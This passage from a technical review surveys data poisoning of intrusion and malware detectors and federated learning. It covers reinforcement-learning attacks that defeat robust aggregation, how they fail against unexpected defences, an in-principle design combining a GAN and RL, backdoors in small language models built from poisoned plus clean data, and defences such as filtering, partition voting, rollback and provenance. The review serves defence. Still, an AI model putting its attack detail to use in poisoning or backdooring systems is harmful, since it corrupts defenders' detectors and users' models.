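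Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, found much the same in a study of attackers who alter labels instead of records. They adjusted the weight on future damage by simulating the attack on past data. With a well-chosen weight, a greedy attack could be as effective as one with full knowledge of the incoming data, and it needed far less computing than reinforcement learning, which they describe as demanding to tune. An attacker who knows how the detector updates may therefore gain little from reinforcement learning. It is more useful when the attacker cannot write down the update rule, or when the best action depends on the situation in a complicated way.

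Their analysis also shows that damage can appear suddenly. In the simplest case they solved, a linear model learns from large batches of records, and the attacker wants it to give the opposite of every correct answer. The model ends up a fraction 1/(1 + C) of the way from the correct model to the attacker's target, where a larger C means a heavier penalty for altering labels. At C = 1.1, the fraction is 48%, and the model still classifies every record correctly. At C = 0.9, it is 53%, and every answer is wrong. Tests with a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s showed a similar collapse, so an operator who watches only accuracy may get little warning.

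The greedy attack also moves the linear model further when batches are small. At C = 1, it moves the model halfway to the target if the model learns from very large batches, and on average three-quarters of the way if the model learns from one record at a time. With single records, the attacker can adapt each change to the record, whereas a large batch averages out the differences the attacker would exploit.

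An attacker can also deliberately delay the damage. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) describes an attack that Pang and colleagues had introduced two years earlier. The attacker first poisons the model while keeping its test accuracy within a normal range. A final batch, designed together with the earlier ones, then causes a severe drop in accuracy in a single update. This attack uses direct optimisation instead of reinforcement learning, but it also relies on the fact that a record's effect depends on what the model has already learned.

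### Practising on a simulated server

Participants in federated learning can read a detector's parameters, which few outsiders can do, because the server regularly sends them the shared model. *Learning to Attack Federated Learning* (Li, Sun and Zheng, 2022) uses this access to train a model poisoning attack by reinforcement learning. Because the attack poisons the model directly, the malicious participants do not need to poison any records.

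In the main tests, 20 of the 100 participants were malicious and worked together. The server selected ten participants at random in each of 1,000 rounds. The attackers knew the server's aggregation rule, its learning rate and how many participants it selected, but not the other participants' data. They proceeded in three stages:

1. For the first 100 rounds, they only watched. The difference between two versions of the shared model reveals roughly the average update that the participants sent. The attackers searched for artificial images and labels that would have produced the same update, and added these to 200 real images of their own.
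2. They built a simulator in which honest participants trained on the estimated data and the server used the known aggregation rule. There they trained a policy whose reward was the increase in the shared model's error.
3. From round 100 they used the latest version of the policy in the real system, while continuing to improve it in the simulator until round 400.

A neural network has too many parameters for a policy to set each one, so the attackers used an ordinary search to find a direction that increases the model's error. The policy set the number of search steps and how much to enlarge the result. Against one defence, it also set how closely the update should resemble a benign one.

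The server used one of four robust aggregation rules in each test:

| Rule | How the server combines the updates |
|---|---|
| Krum | It scores each update by its distance from its nearest neighbours, uses the one with the lowest score and discards the rest |
| Clipped median | It shortens any update above a maximum length, then takes the median of each parameter separately |
| Geometric median | It finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates |
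| FLTrust | It computes its own update from a small trusted data set, scales the others to the same length and gives more weight to those that point in a similar direction |

If nine companies propose to raise a parameter by about 0.1 and a tenth company proposes to raise it by 5, Krum picks one of the nine updates. But if it picks a malicious update, nothing from the honest participants offsets it. Krum also has trouble when honest participants have very different data, because their updates are no longer close together. In *FedStrategist* (2025), a study with 5 malicious participants out of 20, Krum failed completely on very uneven data, and no fixed rule worked best in every setting. Companies with dissimilar networks might face the same problem if they trained an intrusion detector together.

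The attack by Li, Sun and Zheng reduced the shared model's accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits to about 10% under Krum, no better than guessing among ten digits. Under the clipped median, accuracy fell to about 50% on average. The competing attacks did less damage, although two of them could use the honest participants' updates, which the learned policy could not. The attack also worked without the estimated images. In one comparison, attackers who trained only on their own data reduced accuracy to at most 20%, compared with less than 10% for those who also used the estimates.

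Long-term planning made the damage last longer under the clipped median. When the server selects five or more malicious participants out of ten, they can pull the median a long way. With 20 malicious participants in the pool, such a selection should happen in about 2.5% of rounds. In one test it happened around round 200, and accuracy dropped sharply under every attack. The model soon recovered from the competing attacks, which aimed only at immediate damage, but accuracy stayed low under the learned policy.

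The attack still did serious damage on MNIST with eight malicious participants out of 100, but not with seven. That threshold is specific to the task. In a test on artificial data, with a network of only 28 parameters and Krum as the defence, Li, Sun and Zheng found that five attackers lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 68.9%. The three competing attacks had practically no effect with five attackers.

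FLTrust resisted the attack best. With 100 representative trusted records on the server, the attack had little effect on a model that recognised handwritten letters and digits. However, attackers who could see those records reduced its accuracy to about 50%. When the trusted records contained too many examples of one character, even attackers who could not see them sometimes did significant damage.

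The attackers had enough time to learn because the real system was slow. Li, Sun and Zheng assumed that the server waited 72 seconds for updates in each round, so 1,000 rounds took 20 hours. Estimating the data took up to two hours and training the policy up to eight, and both could start at the beginning. With a larger network for colour photographs, training the policy alone took about 20 hours on their computer, though they expected better hardware to cut this considerably.

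This attack is defence-aware because the attackers designed the simulator around a known rule, and it is a feedback attack because the policy responded to the current model. The attackers kept training the policy during the attack, but always against the same defence. It would have been a relearning attack if the server had changed its rule and the attackers had retrained the policy for the new one. Li, Sun and Zheng suggest that changing the rule or the number of selected participants during training might be a good defence, but they did not test it.

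### When the simulator has the wrong defence

A year later, *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to plant backdoors, using only 5 malicious participants out of 100. The policy controlled settings such as the share of local images with the trigger, the learning rate and how far to pull the finished update back towards an honest one. Its reward was based on both the success of the backdoor and accuracy on ordinary images.

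Within 100 rounds, the backdoor worked on nearly 100% of images with the trigger under both Krum and the median. Under norm bounding, which limits the length of each update, it took about 220 rounds to reach that level, while an older attack never got above 50%. In a test with plain averaging, the attackers stopped after 100 rounds, and 200 rounds later the backdoor still worked 80% of the time. Backdoors from three older attacks had fallen below 40% by then.

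The backdoor also survived two methods for removing backdoors from a finished model. One limits the output of individual neurons, and the other deletes some neurons. Li, Wu and colleagues had included both methods in the simulator, so the policy received its reward only if the backdoor survived them.

They then gave the attackers a simulator that assumed plain averaging and no other protection, while the real server used norm bounding. This time the attack failed, because without a limit in the simulator the policy had learned to send large updates, which the real defence could easily filter out. The researchers suggested that attackers in this position should prepare for the strictest defence they consider likely and keep updating the policy with feedback from the real system, but left both ideas to future work. They also doubted that attackers could learn a policy from scratch on the real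 system, where they would get too few chances to act and too little feedback.

It is unclear how often attackers would know the aggregation rule. According to *AMA* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the rule and the honest participants' updates are usually hard for attackers to obtain, and attacks that depend on them become weak and unstable. But operators cannot count on secrecy, because an attacker might guess correctly among the few well-known rules, and an insider could find out which one is used.

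*A Meta-Reinforcement Learning-Based Poisoning Attack Framework Against Federated Learning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses meta-learning, which trains a policy on many related tasks so that it can cope with new ones. The attack infers what data the participants hold from the shared model's updates, simulates the system with the inferred data, and learns how much to scale each layer of an update and how much noise to add. It reduced accuracy to around 10% on three data sets under various aggregation rules.

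The result suggests that an operator gains little by choosing secretly among the rules such an attacker has prepared for. It is weaker evidence about defences that work on a different principle. Training against several ways of averaging updates may not help the attacker against a server that checks each update against trusted data, or one that removes participants after repeated suspicious behaviour. A convincing test would leave a whole type of defence out of the training and count how many real rounds the attacker needs to adapt to it.

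### Combining reinforcement learning with a GAN

In principle, a GAN and reinforcement learning could complement each other in an attack on telemetry. The GAN would generate the records, and the learned policy would select which kind to send, when and how many. Suppose an attacker wants the file server's 340-megabyte transfers to look normal. The policy might call for an outgoing transfer of 180 megabytes at two in the morning, and the GAN would fill in a matching duration, packet count and set of gaps. The following week, the policy might call for 200 megabytes or wait.

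This division of labour would also make learning easier, because the policy would choose two or three numbers per record instead of values for more than 80 features. Li, Sun and Zheng simplified their policy's task in a similar way. The attacker could also let the policy adjust the balance between realism and damage, which Muñoz-González and colleagues fixed in advance for pGAN.

But the two methods also conflict. The planners that Zhang and colleagues tested did well partly because they made large changes early, and a realistic generator would rule those changes out. The attack can still work when the size of each change is limited. In the running-mean example, changing every record to 1 still has a cost of only 430. But that attacker controls all the records, and one who controls 1% of them could do much less with the same small changes.

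The attacker would also need a good deal of information:

- a sample of the victim's ordinary telemetry, to train the generator
- some sign of whether a record entered the training set
- the time of each retraining
- the new detector's verdict on the activity the attacker wants to hide

An intruder inside the network might collect the traffic sample. The other three are much harder to obtain.

Even an attacker who could observe the real system perfectly would take too long to learn on it. Li, Sun and Zheng used 80,000 simulated steps to train their policy against Krum. With a real detector that retrained once a night, that many steps would have taken 219 years. A more efficient method might need far fewer steps, but probably still too many for a detector that retrains once a week. The attacker would therefore have to train the policy on a simulator that imitates the victim's filter, labelling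 process and retraining schedule as well as its traffic.

Zhou and colleagues combined a GAN with reinforcement learning, using the GAN to reconstruct the participants' data so that the attackers could build a better simulator. The attackers sent manipulated updates to the server and never added the GAN's output to anyone's training set. The experiment therefore shows that a GAN can help an attacker practise, but it does not test whether generated records could get past a filter on incoming telemetry.

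Other experiments cover separate parts of the combination. *BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) uses clean-label data to attack federated learning with robust aggregation. Malicious participants choose which of their correctly labelled samples to train on, rather than forging updates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Partially Observable Data Poisoning Attack in Crowdsensing Systems* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who cannot see the whole state of the system, which is more realistic for telemetry. Crowdsensing data are similar to telemetry because many people's devices report measurements, but the system combines them into an estimate rather than using them to detect attacks.

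In a thesis, Merzouk (2024) tested backdoor attacks on intrusion detectors trained by federated learning. Merzouk varied four settings of the attack and found that each can determine whether it succeeds. A policy could learn to adjust such settings, as in the backdoor attack by Li, Wu and colleagues.

Reinforcement learning has been used for longer in evasion than in poisoning. *Adapting Under Fire* (Rivas, Saika and colleagues, 2025) trained an attacker to alter malicious packets from two public traffic collections until a detector accepted them. The allowed changes, such as a different time-to-live value or window size, were meant to leave the packets working. The detector also adapted, and one way it could do so was by using its own confident predictions as labels, which can turn successful evasion into poisoning. But the attacker was rewarded for deceiving the current detector, so training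 did not favor the packets that would do the most harm to the next version.

No published experiment or documented incident appears to involve using a GAN and reinforcement learning together to poison a pipeline that retrains a detector on telemetry. There is no report that the attackers in the Gmail and VirusTotal cases used either technique.

A public file-scanning service would be the most plausible first target, because it would give an attacker much more feedback than a private network monitor. But the generator would have to produce working programs, and the policy would still have to distinguish the effect of the attacker's files from the effect of everyone else's.

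## Checking data before a detector is trained on it

An operator who cannot stop an attacker from sending records can still choose which records the next detector learns from. Data validation means testing records, or their effect on a model, before the model goes into service. Any such test will miss some poisoned records and hold back some legitimate ones, which somebody then has to examine or discard. The number of legitimate records held back often determines whether the test is practical for a company.

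### Removing outliers

The simplest check discards records that look unusual. The rationale, according to Cinà and colleagues, is that a poisoned record must differ from the rest of the training data to have any effect.

In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) built such a filter for operators who can vet a small part of their data by hand. For each label, the filter measures how far the vetted records lie from their neighbours and sets a distance limit that, for example, 99% of them fall within. It then discards any new record that exceeds the limit for its label. Unlike some other filters, it doesn't require the operator to guess how much of the data is poisoned.

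The main tests used poison from the two-level optimisation, computed by an attacker who knew everything about the classifier but did not account for the outlier filter. Adding 40 poisoned emails to a training set of 200 raised a spam classifier's error from 11.2% to 19.5%, and four of the five outlier methods tested brought it back to 12% or less. On images of the digits 1 and 7, adding 160 poisoned images to a training set of 800 raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%. The best method reduced it to 7.0%, almost twice the error without poisoning.

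The method that did best on the emails did worst on the digit images. It compares how densely records are packed in different regions, and density is hard to estimate when records have many features. The emails had 54 features and the images had 784. A flow record with 80 features is closer to the emails, and a malware description with more than 2,000 has far more features than the images.

Cruder poison was harder to filter. When the attacker gave randomly chosen emails the wrong label, the error was 18.0% without the filter and 14.9% with it, so filtering undid less than half of the damage. A mislabelled ordinary email can lie close to other ordinary emails, where a filter that relies on distance alone will miss it. Poison designed to evade a filter, like that of Koh and colleagues, is harder still to catch. The trusted sample must also be clean, or the attacker can poison the filter.

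With the limit set at 99%, a company that collects a million honest telemetry records loses about 10,000 of them each time it retrains. The lost records are the unusual ones, such as month-end transfers, newly installed servers and the first few examples of a new kind of attack, and the next detector has the most to learn from them.

### Agreement among several models

Dolejš and colleagues use a different check in their malware pipeline. Three models assess each new file, one from its byte values, one from the text and library names it contains, and one from its structure. The pipeline adds the file to the training set only if all three agree. The models were trained on data separate from the detector's training set, so poisoning the detector would not immediately corrupt the check.

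The team tried this on the malicious files it had altered most heavily. The structural model alone stopped 94.2% of them, the byte model 25.0% and the content model 18.4%. Together, the three models stopped 95.6%. The structural model's success is not surprising, because extra sections and extra imported functions change a file's structure.

The check kept 84.5% of clean data. A pipeline that receives 100,000 clean files a day would hold back 15,500. If an analyst needs five minutes for each, reviewing them would take about 1,290 hours a day, the work of about 160 people on eight-hour shifts. The pipeline could discard the files instead, but it would then train mainly on files that three existing models already handle easily.

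Much of that burden may be avoidable. In a separate test on clean files, the structural model wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones, the content model 7.6% and the byte model 17.6%. Using the structural model alone would have stopped almost as much of this poison and might have held back about 5,000 of every 100,000 harmless files. This comparison is rough because the 84.5% comes from a different set of files. The other two models might still be needed against an attacker who changes something other than structure.

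The 95.6% filtering rate also does not apply to the most harmful files, which had only two added imports. Dolejš and colleagues describe this kind of alteration as highly detectable by the structural model, but they list filtering rates only for the heavily altered files. Even at 95.6%, an attacker would get about one in every 23 submitted files accepted. Submitting that many to a public scanning service may take little effort, although analysts could notice the 22 rejected files.

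Only the false labels did harm, so the check has to stop those labels, and a file can go back into the training set once an analyst has labeled it correctly. An operator mainly worried about missed malware could send analysts only the disputed files that are about to enter the training set labeled harmless.

The experiment did not cover many rounds of retraining. Over that many rounds, the three models would also become outdated and need training on newer files. If those files come from the same feed, an attacker can gradually poison the check as well as the detector.

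### Looking for poisoned clusters

A vetted sample is expensive in security because only experts can tell whether a flow or a program is labelled correctly. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents a check that needs no trusted data. It targets clean-label backdoors that make harmful activity look harmless. These attacks place the trigger in training records labelled harmless, so the defender can treat the records labelled harmful as free of it.

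The check has four steps:

1. A simple decision tree picks out the features that matter most to the verdict, 4 out of about 1,100 for network traffic and 16 out of about 2,300 for malware.
2. A clustering method groups the harmless records that have similar values for these features. Poisoned records share a trigger, so they tend to end up together in a small cluster.
3. A model trains on the largest cluster and all the records labelled harmful. The procedure measures the model's error on every other cluster, adds the clusters with the lowest error to the training data, and repeats this until it has accepted 80% of the clusters.
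4. The operator either discards the remaining clusters or patches them, which means replacing the values of their important features with values drawn from accepted records.

Discarding a fifth of the clusters removes much less than a fifth of the data, because the largest cluster usually holds at least half of the training set.

The researchers used the Neris botnet data to test the check on the backdoors in network flows that Severi had helped develop the year before. They also tested it on similar backdoors in malware detectors. The table shows how often the backdoors worked against detectors built from decision trees.

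| Data | Poisoning rate | No defence | Discarding | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network flows | 0.1% | 50.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Network flows | 1% | 88.5% | 0.2% | 9.8% |
| Network flows | 5% | 79.9% | 0% | 11.0% |
| Malware | 0.5% | 24.5% | 6.2% | 25.7% |
| Malware | 1% | 34.3% | 7.0% | 25.1% |
| Malware | 2% | 59.4% | 21.0% | 68.2% |

Discarding worked well on network flows but reduced accuracy somewhat. Its F1 score on clean traffic ranged from 86% to 97%, compared with 91% to 95% for patching. On malware, patching gave fewer false alarms, about 1.6% of harmless files instead of 2.1%, but it was a poor defence. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the backdoor worked more often after patching than with no defence. In a variant that chose suspicious clusters by how much the error changed when they were added to the training data, patching raised the success rate of one stealthy backdoor from 3.9%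 to 19.9%. The malware figures average only two runs for each attack, but the increase appeared at several poisoning rates. An operator considering patching would have to measure its effect first.

An attacker who knows about the check can weaken it. Severi and colleagues point out that building a trigger partly from unimportant features would scatter the poison over more clusters but make the backdoor less reliable. More of the triggers generated by a Bayesian network also got through, because they resembled ordinary traffic. The procedure also relies on the attacker being unable to set labels. It never examines data labelled harmful, so it would miss poison added with that label, for example to cause false alarms.

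### Measuring what a batch does to the model

An operator can judge a record by its effect on a model instead of by how it looks. The operator trains one model with the record and another without it, tests both on trusted records, and rejects the record if it lowers accuracy. Researchers proposed this method for spam filters in 2008 under the name RONI, for "reject on negative impact".

Paudice and colleagues note that the method stops some attacks but takes a lot of computation, and that it can give wrong results by chance when the data set is small compared with the number of features. If training takes one minute, testing a million records one at a time takes almost two years. Testing them in batches of 1,000 takes about 17 hours, but a batch with 990 useful records and ten poisoned ones may still improve accuracy overall and so pass the test.

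Small effects are also hard to detect. Suppose the trusted set contains 2,000 harmful files and each day's batch lowers the detector's recall by 0.2 percentage points. The detector then misses four more files each day, which is easily within the normal variation between training runs. After 40 days recall has fallen by eight points, almost as much as in the malware experiment, although no daily comparison looked alarming. Comparing the detector with a fixed older version would reveal the loss.

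A trusted set also reveals only the errors it contains examples of, so a backdoored model passes if no record in the set contains the trigger.

Testing batches separately has a further weakness. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) showed that poison with little effect of its own can create a backdoor once clean data is added. In one experiment, the researchers took a network that could already recognise handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label "7". The training set also contained correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. Afterwards, when the patch was put on new images of a 5, 6, 8 or 9, the network read them as a 7 in only 9.8% of cases.

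The researchers then added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4, with correct labels and no patch in that corner. The backdoor now worked on 60.5% of the patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, although none of the poisoned images showed those digits. Adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the figure to 6.2%, so adding more data was not in itself the cause.

In the poison, the patch always appears together with a digit from 0 to 4, so training can link the false label to either. The clean images show the same digits without the patch and without the false label, which leaves the patch as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

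L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + q k))

Here n is the number of poisoned examples, k is the number of clean ones, and q is the similarity between the two, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same kind of data. The constants a and c represent how strongly training suppresses links to the ordinary content and to the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data. It rises to 37% with 1,000 similar clean examples and to 76% with 100,000, but stays at 3% if the clean data is unrelated.

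Experiments with small language models gave curves of the same shape. In one, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone had no effect. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples, the model showed the attacker's behaviour in 72% of its answers to prompts with the trigger. With that much clean data, about 500 poisoned examples were enough for the model to start learning the behaviour.

None of these experiments used security data, but the effect was strongest when the clean data closely matched the poisoned data. Flow records all share one format, so a company's clean logs would closely match a supplier's poisoned ones. An operator who trained a trial model on the supplier's batch alone might find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by merging the batch with the company's logs. A trial should therefore use the whole training set, once with the batch and once without it. This also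 helps against accumulative poisoning, in which the last batch does damage only because of the earlier ones.

Testing the mixture still will not reveal a backdoor unless some test records carry the trigger. In the digit experiment, the patch almost always caused a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 to be classified as a 7, with or without clean data, so the batch would have failed a test that included patched images of those digits. An operator who does not know the trigger cannot design that test. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source, such as its templates or tags, before mixing data from several sources. They did not test the idea, and it would not help if the trigger were a feature the detector needs, such as the gaps between packets.

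### Voting with a guarantee

All the checks so far can fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet. Some training methods instead come with a proof that limits how much poisoned records can change the result. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote on every new input. A hash function computes a number from each record's contents, and that number alone decides which part the record goes into. Adding or removing one record therefore changes only one part and one model, and at most one vote on each input.

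Suppose an operator splits a million flow records among 51 models, about 19,600 each. On some new flow, 39 models vote "harmful" and 12 vote "harmless". In the worst case, each record an attacker inserts flips one model's vote. After 13 insertions the vote is 26 to 25 and the verdict is unchanged, but a fourteenth could reverse it. In general, a verdict can tolerate a number of insertions equal to half the winning margin, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. Altering an existing record counts as removing one and adding another, so this verdict can tolerate only six alterations.

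The proof holds whatever the inserted records look like and however much the attacker knows. But 13 records in a million is a poisoning rate of only 0.0013%. That would just cover the ten records Spelter and colleagues used to plant a backdoor, but an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data has 1,000 records. Tolerating 1,000 insertions requires a margin of 2,000 votes, and therefore at least 2,000 models that all agree. With 2,000 models, each would train on 500 records. If one record in a thousand is harmful, about 60% of the models would have no harmful records in their training data.

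Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on images. In the table, the guarantee is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still certain to be classified correctly.

| Data set | Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
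| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

Digits are so easy to classify that models trained on 20 images each are right about half the time, and 3,000 of these models together are right 93% of the time. On the harder tasks, using more models reduced both the accuracy and the guarantee, because the weaker models no longer agreed. Detecting malware and intrusions is probably closer to the harder tasks.

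The guarantees are better if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then learn the general structure of the data from the full set of unlabelled records, and only the labels have to be divided among them. For CIFAR-10, this raised the guarantee to 392 changed labels with an accuracy of 89%. This approach would suit a company that trusts its sensors but hires an outside firm to label their records.

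The voting guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger does not already deceive models trained on unpoisoned data, a condition set out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). This condition can fail in security, where Severi and colleagues found that one of their generated triggers often misled a neural network without any poisoning. Such an attack is evasion, which no check on the training data can prevent.

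*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later proved larger guarantees by using each record in several models according to a fixed scheme, though Severi and colleagues call the improvement modest. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that the number of poisoned records any method can tolerate is roughly the size of the training set divided by the number of clean records that the best learner needs. If so, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the optimum, and there may not be much more to gain. A detector that needs 20,000 records to learn its task could then tolerate on the order of 50 poisoned records in a million, not 1,000.

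These guarantees describe the worst case, and a real attacker may need far more records. Even so, Severi and colleagues rule out certified methods for security products because they reduce accuracy too much, and false alarms are expensive. If the data were partitioned by source instead of by record, the 13 would count compromised sources. That would be a more useful guarantee, provided the operator can reliably tell where each record came from.

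### A fixed baseline for the running mean

The running-mean detector from the earlier examples uses a new record's distance from the current mean m, which the attacker is moving, to decide both whether to raise an alarm and whether to learn from the record. Suppose the operator separates these two decisions. The detector still raises an alarm if a record lies more than r from m, but it updates m only if the record lies within r of a fixed, trusted baseline at 0.

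The attacker's best record is now always r, wherever m has got to. Clean records are on average at 0 and all pass the test. One arrival therefore changes m on average by

s[f(r − m) + (1 − f)(0 − m)] = s(f r − m)

and the mean settles at f r. The table compares the resting points for r = 3.

| Attacker's share of arrivals | Test around m, clean records all at 0 | Test around m, clean records spread evenly from −3 to 3 | Fixed test, either kind of clean data |
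|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 1.29 | no limit | 0.90 |
| 60% | no limit | no limit | 1.80 |

The fixed test prevents the runaway because it accepts no record beyond r, so the mean can't move beyond r either. If the clean records all sit at 0, the test makes little difference to an attacker with a small share, who needs 6.7% of arrivals to get the harmful record at 3.2 accepted, compared with 6.25% with the moving test. If the clean records are spread out, the share needed rises much more, from 3.1% to 6.7%, because the fixed test keeps the clean records at the far end that the moving test rejects.

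However, the fixed test also rejects legitimate change. Suppose the company grows and its normal transfers rise slowly from 0 to 7. The original detector would adapt to the rise. With the fixed test, the detector stops learning when normal records pass 3, so m stays just below 3. Once normal records pass about 6, they all trigger alarms.

Someone then has to choose a new baseline from records that the operator has checked in some other way. An operator who instead moves the baseline to the current mean every month loses the protection of the fixed test. An attacker with a tenth of arrivals then moves the baseline to 0.30 the first time and then to 0.33, where the mean would have settled without the fixed test. An attacker with more than half of the arrivals can again push it without limit.

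*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) proves guarantees for this kind of detector against an attacker who watches every update and reacts to it. The paper assumes a running mean with the same update rule, a fixed share of poisoned arrivals, and an attacker who can choose any record within a fixed distance of the true mean. This distance limit amounts to a fixed test whose baseline is the true mean. Under these assumptions, the paper proves an upper bound on the long-run average squared error that holds for any strategy the attacker follows.

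Bose and colleagues also worked out limits on the damage from poisoning for simple linear classifiers, and tested them on images and on ratings of chatbot answers. With 1% to 5% of the image data poisoned, none of three simulated attacks did more damage than the limit. The limits also helped in choosing the learning rate and other settings, since a poor choice left the classifier much more vulnerable. Their recommendation to add random noise to each update of the running mean is puzzling. They report a lower error under attack, but an attacker who sees every update can allow for the noise, which then only adds to the error, so it should not help in the worst case. They left deep networks to future work.

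### Releasing in stages and going back

After a new detector passes its checks, the operator can still limit the damage from a mistake by installing it on a few machines first. Suppose a company's machines receive 1,000 harmful files a day and a poisoned update lowers recall by 8.7 percentage points, as in the malware experiment. The update lets through 87 more of these files a day if the operator installs it on every machine, but about four more if the operator installs it on 5% of them.

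A small first release limits the harm but may not reveal it, because users complain about false alarms within hours, while a missed attack may go unnoticed for months. In the experiment by Dolejš and colleagues, the poisoning reduced false alarms, so a company that judged the first stage by complaints would have mistaken the update for an improvement and sped up the release.

A release test should therefore measure missed attacks and false alarms separately, on trusted records that are never used for training. It should also record the cut-off score, because a jump as large as the one in that experiment is itself a warning. Setting the cut-off on trusted files instead of data that may be poisoned would probably have recovered much of the lost recall, but the experiment did not test this.

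Keeping an older detector running beside the new one helps catch backdoors. The trigger may never occur in ordinary traffic, in which case no test before release will find it. When the attacker first uses it, the new detector classifies the activity as harmless, but an older one trained before the poisoning may still classify it as harmful. Analysts can examine such disagreements. If the two detectors disagree in this direction on 0.1% of a million daily records, the operator would have to group or sample 1,000 cases a day. The older detector should date from well before the new one, because under slow poisoning last week's version has nearly the same faults as this week's.

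If a detector is found to be poisoned, the operator can try to repair it or replace it with an earlier version. Cinà and colleagues describe several kinds of repair, including further training on clean data. Severi and colleagues tested a repair called selective amnesia on the botnet data. This method trains the network on random labels until it loses both the backdoor and its ability to do its task, then retrains it for the task on clean records. With clean records equal to 1% of the training set, the repair failed. With 5%, the backdoor's success rate fell from about 65% to 30%, and even 10% did not remove the backdoor completely. A company with that many vetted records might do better to use them to check the data before training.

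Restoring an earlier version of the detector is simpler, if a clean one still exists. If a company retrains every night, keeps the last 30 versions, and discovers that poisoning began 40 days ago, all 30 may be affected. Keeping one version a month for several years would solve this problem and take little storage, but the restored detector would not have been trained on malware that had appeared since.

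The operator also has to remove the poisoned records, or the next nightly retraining will restore the fault. If nobody can tell which records are poisoned, the safe course is to discard everything collected since the poisoning began, including 40 days of legitimate data. The attacker may also still be active. In the running-mean example, resetting m to 0 undoes the whole attack, but if a tenth of arrivals are still poisoned and the test around m is unchanged, m returns to 0.2 after about 1,020 records.

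## Recording and verifying where data came from

After a poisoning attack, an operator who knows where each record came from may have to discard only the data from one machine or one supplier, instead of everything collected since the attack began.

Provenance is verifiable information about which source produced a record, when, by what path it reached the training set, and who changed it on the way. For the file server's 340-megabyte transfer, it might show that sensor 17 wrote the flow record at 02:14 on 3 March and that a forwarding program passed it to the central log a minute later. It might also show that version 6 of the feature extraction code turned the record into numbers the following night, but it would not show whether the transfer was a theft.

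### Signatures, logs, attestation and versions

A hash exposes a changed record only if the attacker cannot also replace the hash. A digital signature solves this problem. The sensor uses a secret key to compute a signature, which is a short code, from each record. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. If someone who controls the forwarding program changes 340 megabytes to 34, the signature no longer matches. The sensor also has to number its records, because signatures alone do not reveal that a record is missing.

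Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, propose a similar comparison between the events a client sent and the events the analytics system received. Their paper covers applications built on language models, some of which adjust themselves using performance telemetry. In one example, an attacker reports false failures for a secure software library and false successes for a malicious one, until a coding assistant starts to recommend the malicious one. The comparison would expose changes made in transit, but not false reports from the client itself. To catch those, they suggest looking for a single source that dominates the statistics, such as one that accounts for 90% of a tool's bad results. They also recommend auditing changes to the rules that weight the data. These are untested proposals from a position paper.

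A tamper-evident log protects records in storage. Each entry contains a hash of the entry before it, so changing or deleting an old entry breaks the chain of hashes from that point on. An attacker with full control of the storage could recompute the whole chain, so the operator regularly copies the latest hash to a separate system. With hourly copies, the attacker can rewrite at most the last hour of entries unnoticed.

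Device attestation protects the stage where the sensor writes the record. As the device starts, a security chip stores hashes of the software being loaded. The chip signs these hashes and a fresh random number from the operator, using a key that the software cannot read. The operator then compares the hashes with those of approved versions. This test would catch an intruder who replaced the sensor's program, but it might miss one who took over the approved program while it was running.

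Dataset versioning protects the later stages. The operator keeps every training set unchanged under its own hash, along with its labels, the feature extraction code and the name of the detector trained on it. The operator can then look up every detector that was trained on a particular record.

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes a system called VAMP that combines several of these measures. The creator of a data set signs a manifest, a description that includes hashes of the data and labels. The training software and the finished model also get manifests, and these can refer to one another, so a user can trace a model back to its original sources. A distributed ledger can hold evidence that nobody has altered a manifest. Before training, the engineer checks that the hashes match the data and software.

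The paper claims that passing all these checks assures the system's integrity. This claim holds only for changes made after signing, and it depends on the paper's assumption that VAMP's own machines are secure.

| Measure | Stage it protects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, numbered records | Transfer from the sensor to storage | False records from a sensor that holds a valid key |
| Tamper-evident log | Storage | Records that were already misleading when they arrived |
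| Device attestation | Writing of the record | Takeover of an approved program after start-up |
| Dataset versions and signed manifests | Feature extraction, training and release | Poison already present in the signed version |

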